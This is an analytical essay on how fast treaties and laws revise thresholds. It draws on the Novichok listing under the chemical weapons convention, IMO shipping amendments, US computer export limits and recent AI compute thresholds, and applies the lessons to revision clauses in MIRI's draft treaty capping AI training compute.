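1. A state submits a proposal, and the OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, has 90 days to recommend that the parties adopt or reject it.
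3. Every party then has 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final.
4. If even one party objects, the conference of all the parties decides at its next session.
5. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of it, unless the Council recommends or the conference sets another period.

Because the Director-General and the Council work at the same time, an unopposed change takes at most 360 days, plus a little time for paperwork. Even if both acted immediately, the objection period and the final wait would take 270 days, or about nine months.

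### How the Novichok listing took 27 months

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, write that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but left them off the treaty's list of chemicals. Naming them might have exposed intelligence sources and helped other states make them. In 2009 a former Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, published their structures in a book, but the list still didn't change. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the issue reached the OPCW's agenda only after someone had used a Novichok agent. A compute cap would have to be revised before any comparable harm occurred.

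On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in Salisbury, England, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement. By 12 April, less than six weeks after the attack, the OPCW had confirmed the identity of the chemical. On 30 June the same chemical, in a discarded perfume bottle, poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them died.

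The diplomacy took much longer. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018. The Director-General's evaluation followed on 14 December, and the Executive Council recommended adoption by consensus on 14 January 2019, 90 days after the proposal. Sanders-Zakre (2019) reports in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* that Russia dissociated itself from the decision.

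Russia had meanwhile made a rival proposal on 29 November 2018, covering five groups of chemicals. Two contained only some of the Novichoks in the joint proposal, and a third added another Novichok. The fourth consisted of carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War. The Council considered the proposal on 25 February 2019 but did not recommend it, because members disagreed about whether the fifth group met the criteria for Schedule 1.

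Russia then objected to the joint proposal, about five days before the deadline. CBW Events, a chronicle of chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, dates the objection to 9 April and says Burundi objected to the Council's decision on the Russian proposal the same day. Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* dates Russia's objection to 10 April and quotes its foreign ministry calling the joint proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view". Both proposals now had to wait for the annual conference in November.

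On 30 April Russia offered to merge the two proposals into a compromise text. The three sponsors refused and insisted that the conference decide on each separately. The OPCW's technical staff had concluded that Russia's fifth group did not meet the criteria, and in September Russia dropped it. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms. The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December, and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date of entry into force.

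| Stage | Dates | Days | Orders of magnitude lost at 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury attack to joint proposal | 4 March to 16 October 2018 | 226 | 0.8 |
| Proposal to Council recommendation | 16 October 2018 to 14 January 2019 | 90 | 0.3 |
| Recommendation to adoption | 14 January to 27 November 2019 | 317 | 1.1 |
| Adoption to entry into force | 27 November 2019 to 7 June 2020 | 193 | 0.7 |
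| Whole process | 4 March 2018 to 7 June 2020 | 826 | 2.9 |

The whole process took 27 months, three times the formal minimum of nine. If nobody had objected, the joint proposal would have become final in mid-April 2019 and binding in mid-October, about eight months earlier than it did. Russia's objection therefore accounts for less than a third of the total. Almost as much time passed before any state made a proposal.

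Better rules could have saved some of this time. The conference could have set a final wait of 30 days instead of 180, and the change would then have taken effect in early January 2020. The objection also went unresolved for more than seven months because the conference meets once a year. A compute treaty could require a special session within weeks of an objection, which might reduce the buffer needed by up to 0.8 orders of magnitude at a growth rate of 20× a year. But Russia dropped its fifth group only in September, so an earlier meeting might have ended in a divided vote or no decision.

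### Why a cap would be harder than a list of nerve agents

The parties gave up very little by listing Novichoks. The OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for them, so no industry would lose a product. The delay also did limited harm, since the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The listing added duties to declare and inspect. If a compute cap is too high, no similar general ban applies unless the drafters write one, for example by forbidding dangerous systems regardless of their training compute. Inspectors would struggle to apply such a ban before a system existed.

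States can also use the 180-day wait to escape the new rules. They did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany, where former Soviet weapons scientists say Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if Russia finished the demolition before June 2020, it would never have to declare the site. Under a compute treaty, developers could spend the same six months rushing through training runs that the lower cap would forbid. The drafters could prevent this by freezing any run above the proposed cap from the day of the proposal until the parties decide.

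Bargaining also left gaps in the list. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that the new list did not cover, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*. A cap in FLOP would leave fewer gaps of this kind, because one number applies to every model design. Negotiators could still fail in a similar way by compromising on a number above the danger level.

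### Why shipping stopped waiting for ratification

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets rules for ships, adopted its no-objection procedure after a procedure that required states to accept each amendment had failed. Under its 1960 convention on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, an amendment took effect only once two-thirds of the parties had accepted it, which was usually more states than it had taken to bring the convention itself into force. Governments adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973, but according to the IMO's *Conventions*, none gathered enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 governments had to write a new convention to include them.

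The 1974 version of SOLAS uses what the IMO calls tacit acceptance. Governments have two years to object to an amendment to most of the technical annexes, though the IMO's safety committee can shorten this to as little as one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

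The main pollution treaty, MARPOL, has a slightly faster timetable. Two-thirds of the parties voting must adopt an amendment. Governments then have at least ten months to object, and if too few do, the amendment takes effect six months later. This minimum of 16 months would use up 1.7 orders of magnitude of a compute cap's margin at 20× a year. The thresholds for blocking an amendment are almost the same as in SOLAS. According to the IMO, a party that formally objects is not bound by the amendment.

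A compute treaty could not safely allow the United States or China that exemption. A blocking threshold based on computing power instead of tonnage would also give the United States a veto, as the 1987 ozone voting rule would.

Even a routine change to MARPOL takes years. Professional Mariner's *IMO approves net-zero regulations for global shipping* reported that in April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a plan for stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic. The committee adopted it at a session that ended on 1 May 2026. According to the IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026), it enters into force on 1 September 2027, 16 months later, and the limits apply a year after that. Ships will therefore not have to comply until nearly three and a half years after the committee approved the plan.

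About six months of that delay came from a separate, much larger measure on carbon emissions. Governments had planned to adopt both at the same session in October 2025, and when they postponed the larger measure, the Atlantic air pollution limits had to wait as well. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from the shipowners' association BIMCO, called the limits one of three "hostage" amendments. An AI treaty could avoid the same problem by keeping decisions on the cap separate from other agenda items.

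### The carbon-pricing framework

The larger measure was the Net-Zero Framework, which would put a price on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. In 2023 the IMO's members had set a target of net-zero emissions by or around 2050. The framework would require ships above 5,000 gross tonnage to use steadily cleaner fuel. Owners of ships that did not meet this requirement would have to use credits from cleaner ships or pay into a fund, which would reward clean ships and help poorer countries adapt.

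The environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to IMarEST's *Experts' latest responses as IMO’s climate deal sets course for net zero*. Adoption would need two-thirds of the votes cast by the treaty's parties, not counting abstentions, so support on the April scale would have been enough. According to the Mærsk Mc-Kinney Møller Center for Zero Carbon Shipping's *How the IMO process works for the NZF*, the framework would enter into force automatically on 1 March 2027 if governments adopted it in October.

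The United States skipped the April meeting and campaigned against the framework over the summer. When governments met from 14 to 17 October, opponents criticized the policy and also proposed explicit acceptance, under which the framework would take effect only after enough governments had formally accepted it. MARPOL allows either method, although BIMCO notes that tacit acceptance had been the norm for 50 years. Explicit acceptance would have restored the rule that had stalled every amendment to the 1960 safety convention.

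Governments never voted on that proposal. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* reports that members voted 57 to 49 for Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn the session for a year. Adjournment needed only a simple majority. The 49 states that opposed it were far short of the two-thirds majority needed for adoption, so the framework might well have failed if its supporters had forced a vote.

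The extra year did not produce a compromise. After the committee's spring session, Lloyd's Register's *MEPC 84 Summary Report* (2026) concluded that governments could not yet reconcile support for the draft with calls to wait until the market was ready. A working group met in late November and also failed to agree on a text. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) cites University College London researchers who found that most states that spoke still favoured the original design. Several delegations opposed it more strongly than before, arguing that the relevant part of MARPOL could not include compulsory payments at all, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

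The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026. It had reserved the last day to resume the adjourned session and possibly adopt the framework, but used it for ordinary business. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that two weeks of talks produced a three-page outline and no legal text. Governments will meet again on 8 April 2027, and the adjourned session could resume that October.

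The outline is weaker than the draft of April 2025. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces two tiers of emissions targets with a single one, which would split in two at an unspecified date. Companies could also invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps profit from them, instead of paying into the fund. Governments have not reached an agreement. If they do, the new rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 1 January 2030, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

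Some of the pressure came from outside the IMO's procedures. The Maritime Executive cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework. No voting rule can protect a state from such threats. A country that leads in AI could put similar pressure on smaller parties, for instance by threatening to withhold chips.

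The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote. He argued that forcing a divisive decision would make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the verification that the rules need. A compute treaty would depend even more on cooperation after the vote, because inspectors would need access to data centres in the countries that would lose most from a lower cap. But waiting would also do much more harm under a compute cap than under the shipping rules.

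### How much time the procedure saves

The shipping record is good evidence that tacit acceptance brings treaty changes into force faster. But governments still have to propose a change and agree to it before the period for objections begins, and most of the delay in both cases came during that earlier stage. The next table converts the delays into orders of magnitude of a compute cap's margin. For the carbon framework, it uses the earliest date now under discussion.

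| Change and period | Months | Lost at 3× a year | At 20× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical list, proposal to entry into force if nobody objects | 12 | 0.47 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| Novichok listing, proposal to entry into force | 20 | 0.78 | 2.14 | 2.92 |
| Novichok listing, attack to entry into force | 27 | 1.08 | 2.94 | 4.02 |
| North-East Atlantic limits, approval to entry into force | 29 | 1.14 | 3.11 | 4.25 |
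| Carbon framework, approval to first compliance | 57 | 2.25 | 6.15 | 8.40 |

Revising a compute cap would probably take less time than the carbon framework suggests. The framework would create a new payment system inside an old pollution treaty, which BIMCO stressed was far from a small adjustment. Parties to a compute treaty would already have accepted a cap and would only be arguing about its level. But the Novichok listing required almost nothing of the parties and still took 20 months from the first proposal. A large cut in the cap would fall somewhere between these two cases.

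Careful drafting could block some of the tactics that opponents used. The treaty could make the no-objection procedure the only way to change the cap, so that nobody could demand ratification halfway through. It could also start the objection period as soon as a technical body publishes a new number, without a prior vote. Opponents would then have to gather enough objections by a deadline, and postponing a meeting would not help them. This would give the technical body a lot of power, and governments that distrusted it might refuse to join.

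Deciding how many objections should stop a change is harder. If one is enough, as under the chemical weapons treaty, any state can delay a cut to the compute cap. A higher threshold prevents that but might drive out a major power, as might the ozone treaty's majority vote. At least one draft AI treaty includes a 90-day rule, but the length of the period matters less than what happens after a state objects.

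Suppose a compute treaty gave states 30 days to object and developers another 30 days to comply. An unopposed cut to the cap would take two months and, with growth of 20× a year, use up 0.22 orders of magnitude of the buffer. If one state delayed the cut by eight months, as Russia did with the Novichok listing, it would use up 1.08. A two-year delay, which is how far the shipping framework has slipped so far, would use up 2.82.

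## National computing thresholds and how often they were revised

A government can change its own computing threshold without other states' consent, so national rules give some idea of how often thresholds change when diplomacy doesn't delay them. The longest record is of US limits on exporting fast computers, which the government raised seven times between 1994 and 2002 and then left unchanged for four years. Thresholds for AI training are much newer. They determine which developers must report to a government or take extra safety measures, but none of them caps the amount of computing a developer can use.

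### The American limits on fast computers

The United States requires a licence to export powerful computers to countries it considers risky, because these computers can help design nuclear weapons as well as forecast the weather. Until 2006 the licensing rules measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures speed, whereas a compute cap limits the total number of operations in a training run. A computer at the highest MTOPS limit, 190,000, would need more than 160,000 years to perform 10^24 operations.

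In 1992 the US Commerce Department required an export licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. The table shows the limit from 1992 onwards. From 1996 it gives the limit for civilian buyers in "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. Military buyers in those countries had a lower limit until 2000. For the February 2000 change, the table gives the date of the announcement.

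| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase | Time since previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7× | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7× | About 2 years |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8× | 3 years 7 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6× | 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4× | 6 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× | 5 months |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× | 14 months |
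| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit | 4 years 1 month |

Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose 974-fold, doubling every year on average. The fastest computers improved at about the same rate. The leading machine on the Top500 list, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, went from about 60 billion operations a second in June 1993 to about 36 trillion in June 2002, a 600-fold gain in nine years. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence for export to Russia under the 1996 rule.

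The yearly average hides long gaps, though. The limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for 43 months, long enough for computers that doubled in speed every year to become twelve times as fast. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) ended this gap but less than doubled the limit. Four more increases followed by March 2002. Even in this busiest period, from August 1999 to March 2002, the limit rose by slightly less than 3× a year. A compute cap would have to fall at least that fast if methods improved 3× a year, the slowest of the rates used to size the margin.

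### The wait for Congress

In November 1997, Congress made it harder to raise the threshold through its defence authorisation law for 1998. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the text as later amended. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any department or agency responsible for security objected in writing within ten days, the sale needed a licence.

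The president could raise this notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, all the potential military uses of the computers, and how those uses would affect American security.

When President Clinton raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the new limit applied immediately, according to *Export Controls* (2000) by GAO, Congress's audit agency (now the Government Accountability Office). But for another six months, exporters still had to give notice of any tier 3 sale above 12,500 MTOPS and wait to see whether an agency objected.

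Computer makers lobbied against the delay. In June 2000 the Congressional Record (2000) printed a letter from their trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, to Senator Harry Reid. The council objected to a six-month wait for products that changed every three months. It complained that a late adjustment, followed by the wait, had kept Apple and IBM from selling single-processor personal computers in some countries the year before. It also told Reid it expected to include votes on computer exports in its guide to how members of Congress treated the industry.

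The House of Representatives had already voted 415 to 8 for a 60-day wait. Reid proposed 30 days, but his amendment failed on a procedural objection. Congress settled on 60 days in October 2000. If AI methods improved 20× a year, a 180-day wait would use up 0.64 orders of magnitude of a compute cap's margin, and a 60-day wait would use up 0.21.

Clinton sent Congress his report on a 28,000 MTOPS notification level in August 2000, while the old six-month waiting period still applied, so that level took effect on 26 February 2001, as the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) had scheduled. In January he announced a further increase to 85,000 MTOPS under the new 60-day rule, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) set 20 March as its starting date. The 28,000 level therefore lasted 22 days.

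In July 1999 the administration promised to review its policy every six months, according to the same notice. It kept to that schedule for about a year and a half. President Bush then announced the increase to 190,000 MTOPS on 2 January 2002, and it took effect that March, according to the Federal Register (2002). The next change came four years later, although the law still required only a 60-day wait.

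### What the auditors criticised

GAO repeatedly found the government's reasons for raising the thresholds inadequate. The government had based its 1996 relaxation on a Stanford University study, which argued that fast computers were too widely available to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for this claim and had not assessed how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. The government justified the 1999 increase by calling the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but GAO told Congress that neither term had a clear definition.

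By December 2000 GAO had concluded that the whole system was ineffective. Buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster, and clusters made from ordinary components had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. A cap on the total FLOP used in training would not have this weakness, because it would count operations wherever the developer performs them, but inspectors would still have to find all the machines.

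The 2002 increase drew the most detailed criticism. The president's report had predicted that ten named companies would soon sell servers of about 190,000 MTOPS. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such servers. Officials had relied on what the industry told them. They could have run a formal study of foreign supply, but senior Commerce officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources.

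GAO also found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials said they had based the level on the market and what they thought they could control, not on what an adversary could do with the machines. The State Department conceded some gaps in the analysis but maintained that clustering had made control impossible. That conflicted with an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which found that clusters were not equivalent to purpose-built machines.

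This record shows that a regulator can revise a limit often without checking whether the new one is safe. The increases may not have been mistakes, since clusters had made the old limits hard to defend. But the parties to a compute cap could also neglect safety if they ask what size of cut developers will accept instead of estimating where danger begins.

### Ten years to replace a bad unit

Replacing MTOPS as the unit took far longer than changing the threshold. The Stanford study called MTOPS a poor basis for export control in 1995, and by 2000 government experts and computer makers agreed that it was out of date. In 2002 the administration said it was reviewing the whole policy, but Defense officials told GAO that the review had no deadline and no formal terms of reference. The Commerce Department said that replacing the unit would require changing the law.

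The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that some of the alternatives were hard to define and others required more confidential data from manufacturers. A 2004 assessment by the Defense and Energy departments led to a new unit, the weighted teraflop, which counts trillions of high-precision operations a second. The formula multiplies a machine's peak speed by 0.9 if it uses vector processors, which repeat one operation across many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it doesn't. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so vector machines needed a licence above about 0.8 trillion operations a second and other machines above 2.5 trillion.

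The United States changed the unit together with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls by consensus. Members received the proposal in April 2005 and agreed to it in December, and the American rule took effect on 24 April 2006. The international part of the process took about one of the more than ten years that had passed since the Stanford study. In 2002, by contrast, the United States had raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS without waiting for the other members, which stayed at 28,000. They agreed to match it that December, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the United States wrote the group's decision into its own rules a year later.

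Officials failed to update some thresholds. One part of the licensing rules treated computers above 500 MTOPS differently from slower ones, and the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" this figure while raising the main limit. A separate anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a 1980s chip. In 2006 the bureau converted this limit into the new unit, as 0.00001 weighted teraflops, instead of raising it. If a compute treaty had several thresholds, such as one for training runs and another for the size of chip clusters, its parties would need to update them all at the same reviews.

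GAO also criticized the new limit. Its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that officials had not documented why they chose 0.75. Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002 would need no licence. The Defense Department replied that computing changed too fast for anyone to list every military use, which the law required.

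### Why falling limits would have fewer friends

The export limit rose because computers kept getting faster. An unchanged limit covered more and more ordinary products, so exporters lost sales and pressed for an increase. A letter from an industry coalition prompted the 2002 change. A compute cap would have to be lowered instead, and developers would have no commercial reason to complain if it stayed the same.

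The wait for Congress delayed a loosening of controls, which gave officials time to consider the security risks. But when a compute cap needed lowering, the same wait would leave it too high for another two to six months. A treaty could require a long notice period for raising the cap and a very short one for lowering it, though developers would object that they need time to plan in both cases.

A falling compute cap would also make enforcement harder, because it would add to the inspectors' backlog. Each increase in the export limit, by contrast, reduced the number of machines that officials had to track. In January 2002 the United States still had about 700 overdue checks on exported computers in China, but some of these concerned machines that were no longer fast enough to fall under the controls.

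### The first thresholds for AI training

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set what *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the first living example of a compute threshold. Developers had to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. These figures were to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own criteria, which the order required it to update regularly.

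The department could have changed the threshold quickly, since it needed no vote in Congress. In September 2024 it proposed a detailed reporting rule that kept 10^26, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. The threshold had lasted less than fifteen months and had never changed. A president can revise or abolish an executive order without Congress, so a compute cap that depended on one would be just as easy to abolish.

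Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but can try to show that the model doesn't belong in this category. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that the training total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. A cap that counted computation the same way would be harder to evade by moving work out of pre-training.

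The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. This resembles the no-objection procedures in the chemical weapons and shipping treaties, except that a state can't block a change on its own. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments.

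Three to six months is fast for an arrangement among 27 countries, although it excludes the time the Commission spends preparing the change. The Commission had not used the power by July 2025, when it published developer guidelines that kept the 10^25 figure.

The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to change it. Larger training budgets bring more models above 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only the most advanced systems, but better methods also make models below it more capable, which is a reason to lower it. If methods have improved 6× a year since June 2024, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 is equivalent to one of almost 10^27 FLOP when the Act was adopted. At 3× a year, the equivalent is about 1.6 × 10^26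 FLOP.

### Yearly reviews in the American states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

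Under the law, California's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year, including the one that contains the compute threshold. The department can only recommend changes, and the state legislature has to pass them. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, fifteen months after the governor signed the law. An ordinary bill passed later that year would take effect in January 2028. Even with yearly reviews, a new threshold could therefore take effect a year after the department recommended it, and the developments that prompted the change might be up to a year old when the review began. Lawmakers can make a bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds majority in both houses.

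*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy and credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's version, the RAISE Act, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models below that threshold if developers had made them by distilling a larger covered model and had spent more than $5 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

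A treaty could deal with distillation in a similar way, by counting the compute behind the larger model towards the smaller one's total. This would slow the loss of margin if inspectors could tell where a model's training data came from, but it would not stop better algorithms from reducing the margin.

### Legal speed and actual use

The next table compares the time each procedure requires with how long the threshold stayed the same, or will have stayed the same when the first review is due. The conversions assume that methods improve 20× a year.

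| Threshold | Time the procedure requires | Orders of magnitude lost | Period without a change | Orders of magnitude lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export limit after October 2000 | 60 days | 0.21 | 49 months, from 2002 to 2006 | 5.3 |
| EU AI Act | 3 to 6 months | 0.33 to 0.65 | At least 13 months, to July 2025 | 1.4 |
| California's SB 53 | About 12 months for an ordinary bill | 1.3 | 15 months until the first review is due | 1.6 |
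| 2023 US executive order | No fixed period | | Almost 15 months, until revoked | 1.6 |

The AI thresholds are too new to count as neglected, and thirteen to fifteen months without a change would be normal for most laws. The export limit is better evidence of neglect, because computers kept improving throughout the four years it stayed the same. Officials could have raised the number again while they worked on a better unit, as they had in 2002, but they had less reason to hurry because the 2002 increase had put the limit ahead of the market.

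In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) give three reasons why lawmakers hesitate to make AI thresholds easy to update. Companies may be unable to plan if the rules change unpredictably. Lawmakers worry that an agency will stretch a law far beyond its original purpose. And the agency may not have the staff or knowledge to choose a good number. GAO's findings support the third reason, because the Commerce Department said it lacked the resources for the study that might have corrected the 2002 forecast.

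Arnold and Bernardo recommend predictable reviews, a named body with enough expertise to carry them out, and a statement of purpose that limits how far a change can go. They also want the agency to be able to act between reviews. These measures would suit a compute cap, but limiting the size of each change could be dangerous. Even an agency that revised the cap on time might be unable to lower it enough to keep up with better methods.

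## Revision clauses in draft treaties that cap training compute

Researchers have drafted treaties that would cap training compute, and most of the drafts include a way to change the cap later. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Its two versions, both from 2025, are *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

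Both versions ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and accept monitoring. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, mainly to stop developers from greatly improving existing models. People could keep using those models, which in mid-2025 included 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The two versions differ most in who can lower the cap.

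### Why MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP

Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* admits. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as compute grows, but they assume fixed methods and data, and those errors are hard to translate into real abilities. MIRI therefore calls the cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build one with the methods available when the treaty begins. MIRI is also betting that any illegal research after that date won't make runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would monitor, dangerous.

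MIRI set the cap low because it considers a cap that is too high far more dangerous than one that is too low. By late 2025 the best models seemed close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons. The cap is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24), two near-frontier models of that year. Scher and colleagues add that this level provides "breathing room and a buffer against algorithmic progress", but they don't say how long the buffer should last.

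Some of that buffer would be gone before the treaty took effect, which MIRI imagined would happen in one to two years. At 3× a year, the published rate it cites, methods would improve by 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude in that time. MIRI already thought newer data pointed to a much faster trend, and at 20× a year the buffer would shrink by 1.3 to 2.6 orders of magnitude. A year has since passed without a treaty. MIRI isn't committed to the exact cap, so negotiators could start from a lower one.

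Monitoring is a reason to set the cap higher. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000. Under the draft, an owner could keep up to 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored data centres. Those 16 chips would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only a week to reach 10^22. If the parties lowered the cap by a factor of 100, they would also have to let owners keep fewer unmonitored chips, and MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably find clusters of 16 even now.

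MIRI hopes to limit how often the cap must be cut by banning most research into better training methods. But Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at 3× a year, and that a similar discovery could come with little warning. Even if the ban mostly worked, the treaty would therefore need a fast way to lower the cap.

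### Lowering the cap under the web version

The web version creates an International Superintelligence Agency. Its technical staff work under a Director-General, who answers to an Executive Council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and the parties elect the other ten members. An urgent cut would go through three steps:

1. The Director-General lowers the cap at once, if waiting would pose a security risk.
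2. The lower cap lasts for 30 days, and the council has to approve it if it is to continue.
3. The council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of the members present and voting.

A less urgent cut would need the same vote before it took effect. If all 15 members voted, eight could make an emergency cut permanent, even if the United States and China objected. However, the council can't decide anything unless ten members are present. Six could therefore keep the cut from becoming permanent by staying away until the 30 days ran out and the old cap returned. The draft has no rule on whether the Director-General could then issue the same emergency cut again.

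Amending the treaty is much harder. Under the site's *Article XIV*, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. One rejection appears to defeat the amendment, unlike in the similar procedure for chemical weapons. The parties also hold a review conference every three years, which can discuss the cap but has no stated power to change it.

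Lowering the cap should not require an amendment, because Article IV lets the technical staff change the thresholds through the faster route. A state that opposed a very deep cut could still argue that the cut changed the article's purpose and therefore required an amendment. The drafters could prevent that dispute by specifying that a cut of any size is a technical change.

### How the paper changes the rules

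The United States and China would have control under the paper's proposal. MIRI's *Summary* describes them as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the only members of the Executive Council.

| | Web version | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states | United States and China at first |
| Making an emergency cut permanent | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Who can block a permanent cut | Eight members by voting no, or six by staying away | Either country |
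| Amending the treaty | Acceptance by every party, or no rejection within 90 days of a council recommendation | Consensus of the council |
| Starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Agency has 30 days to respond or ask for more time, and silence counts as approval | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |

The Director-General can still order a 30-day emergency cut. After that, either country can restore the old cap by withholding its approval. Each country also has a general veto over the technical staff's decisions, which it might use to cancel the cut sooner.

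Scher and colleagues argue that a council with few members can respond faster and reflects who leads in AI. This defence is reasonable, since the two countries could ignore a cut that both opposed. They also argue that requiring consensus protects the cap from short-term pressure to relax it. But if methods keep improving, the same rule makes it harder to lower an outdated cap.

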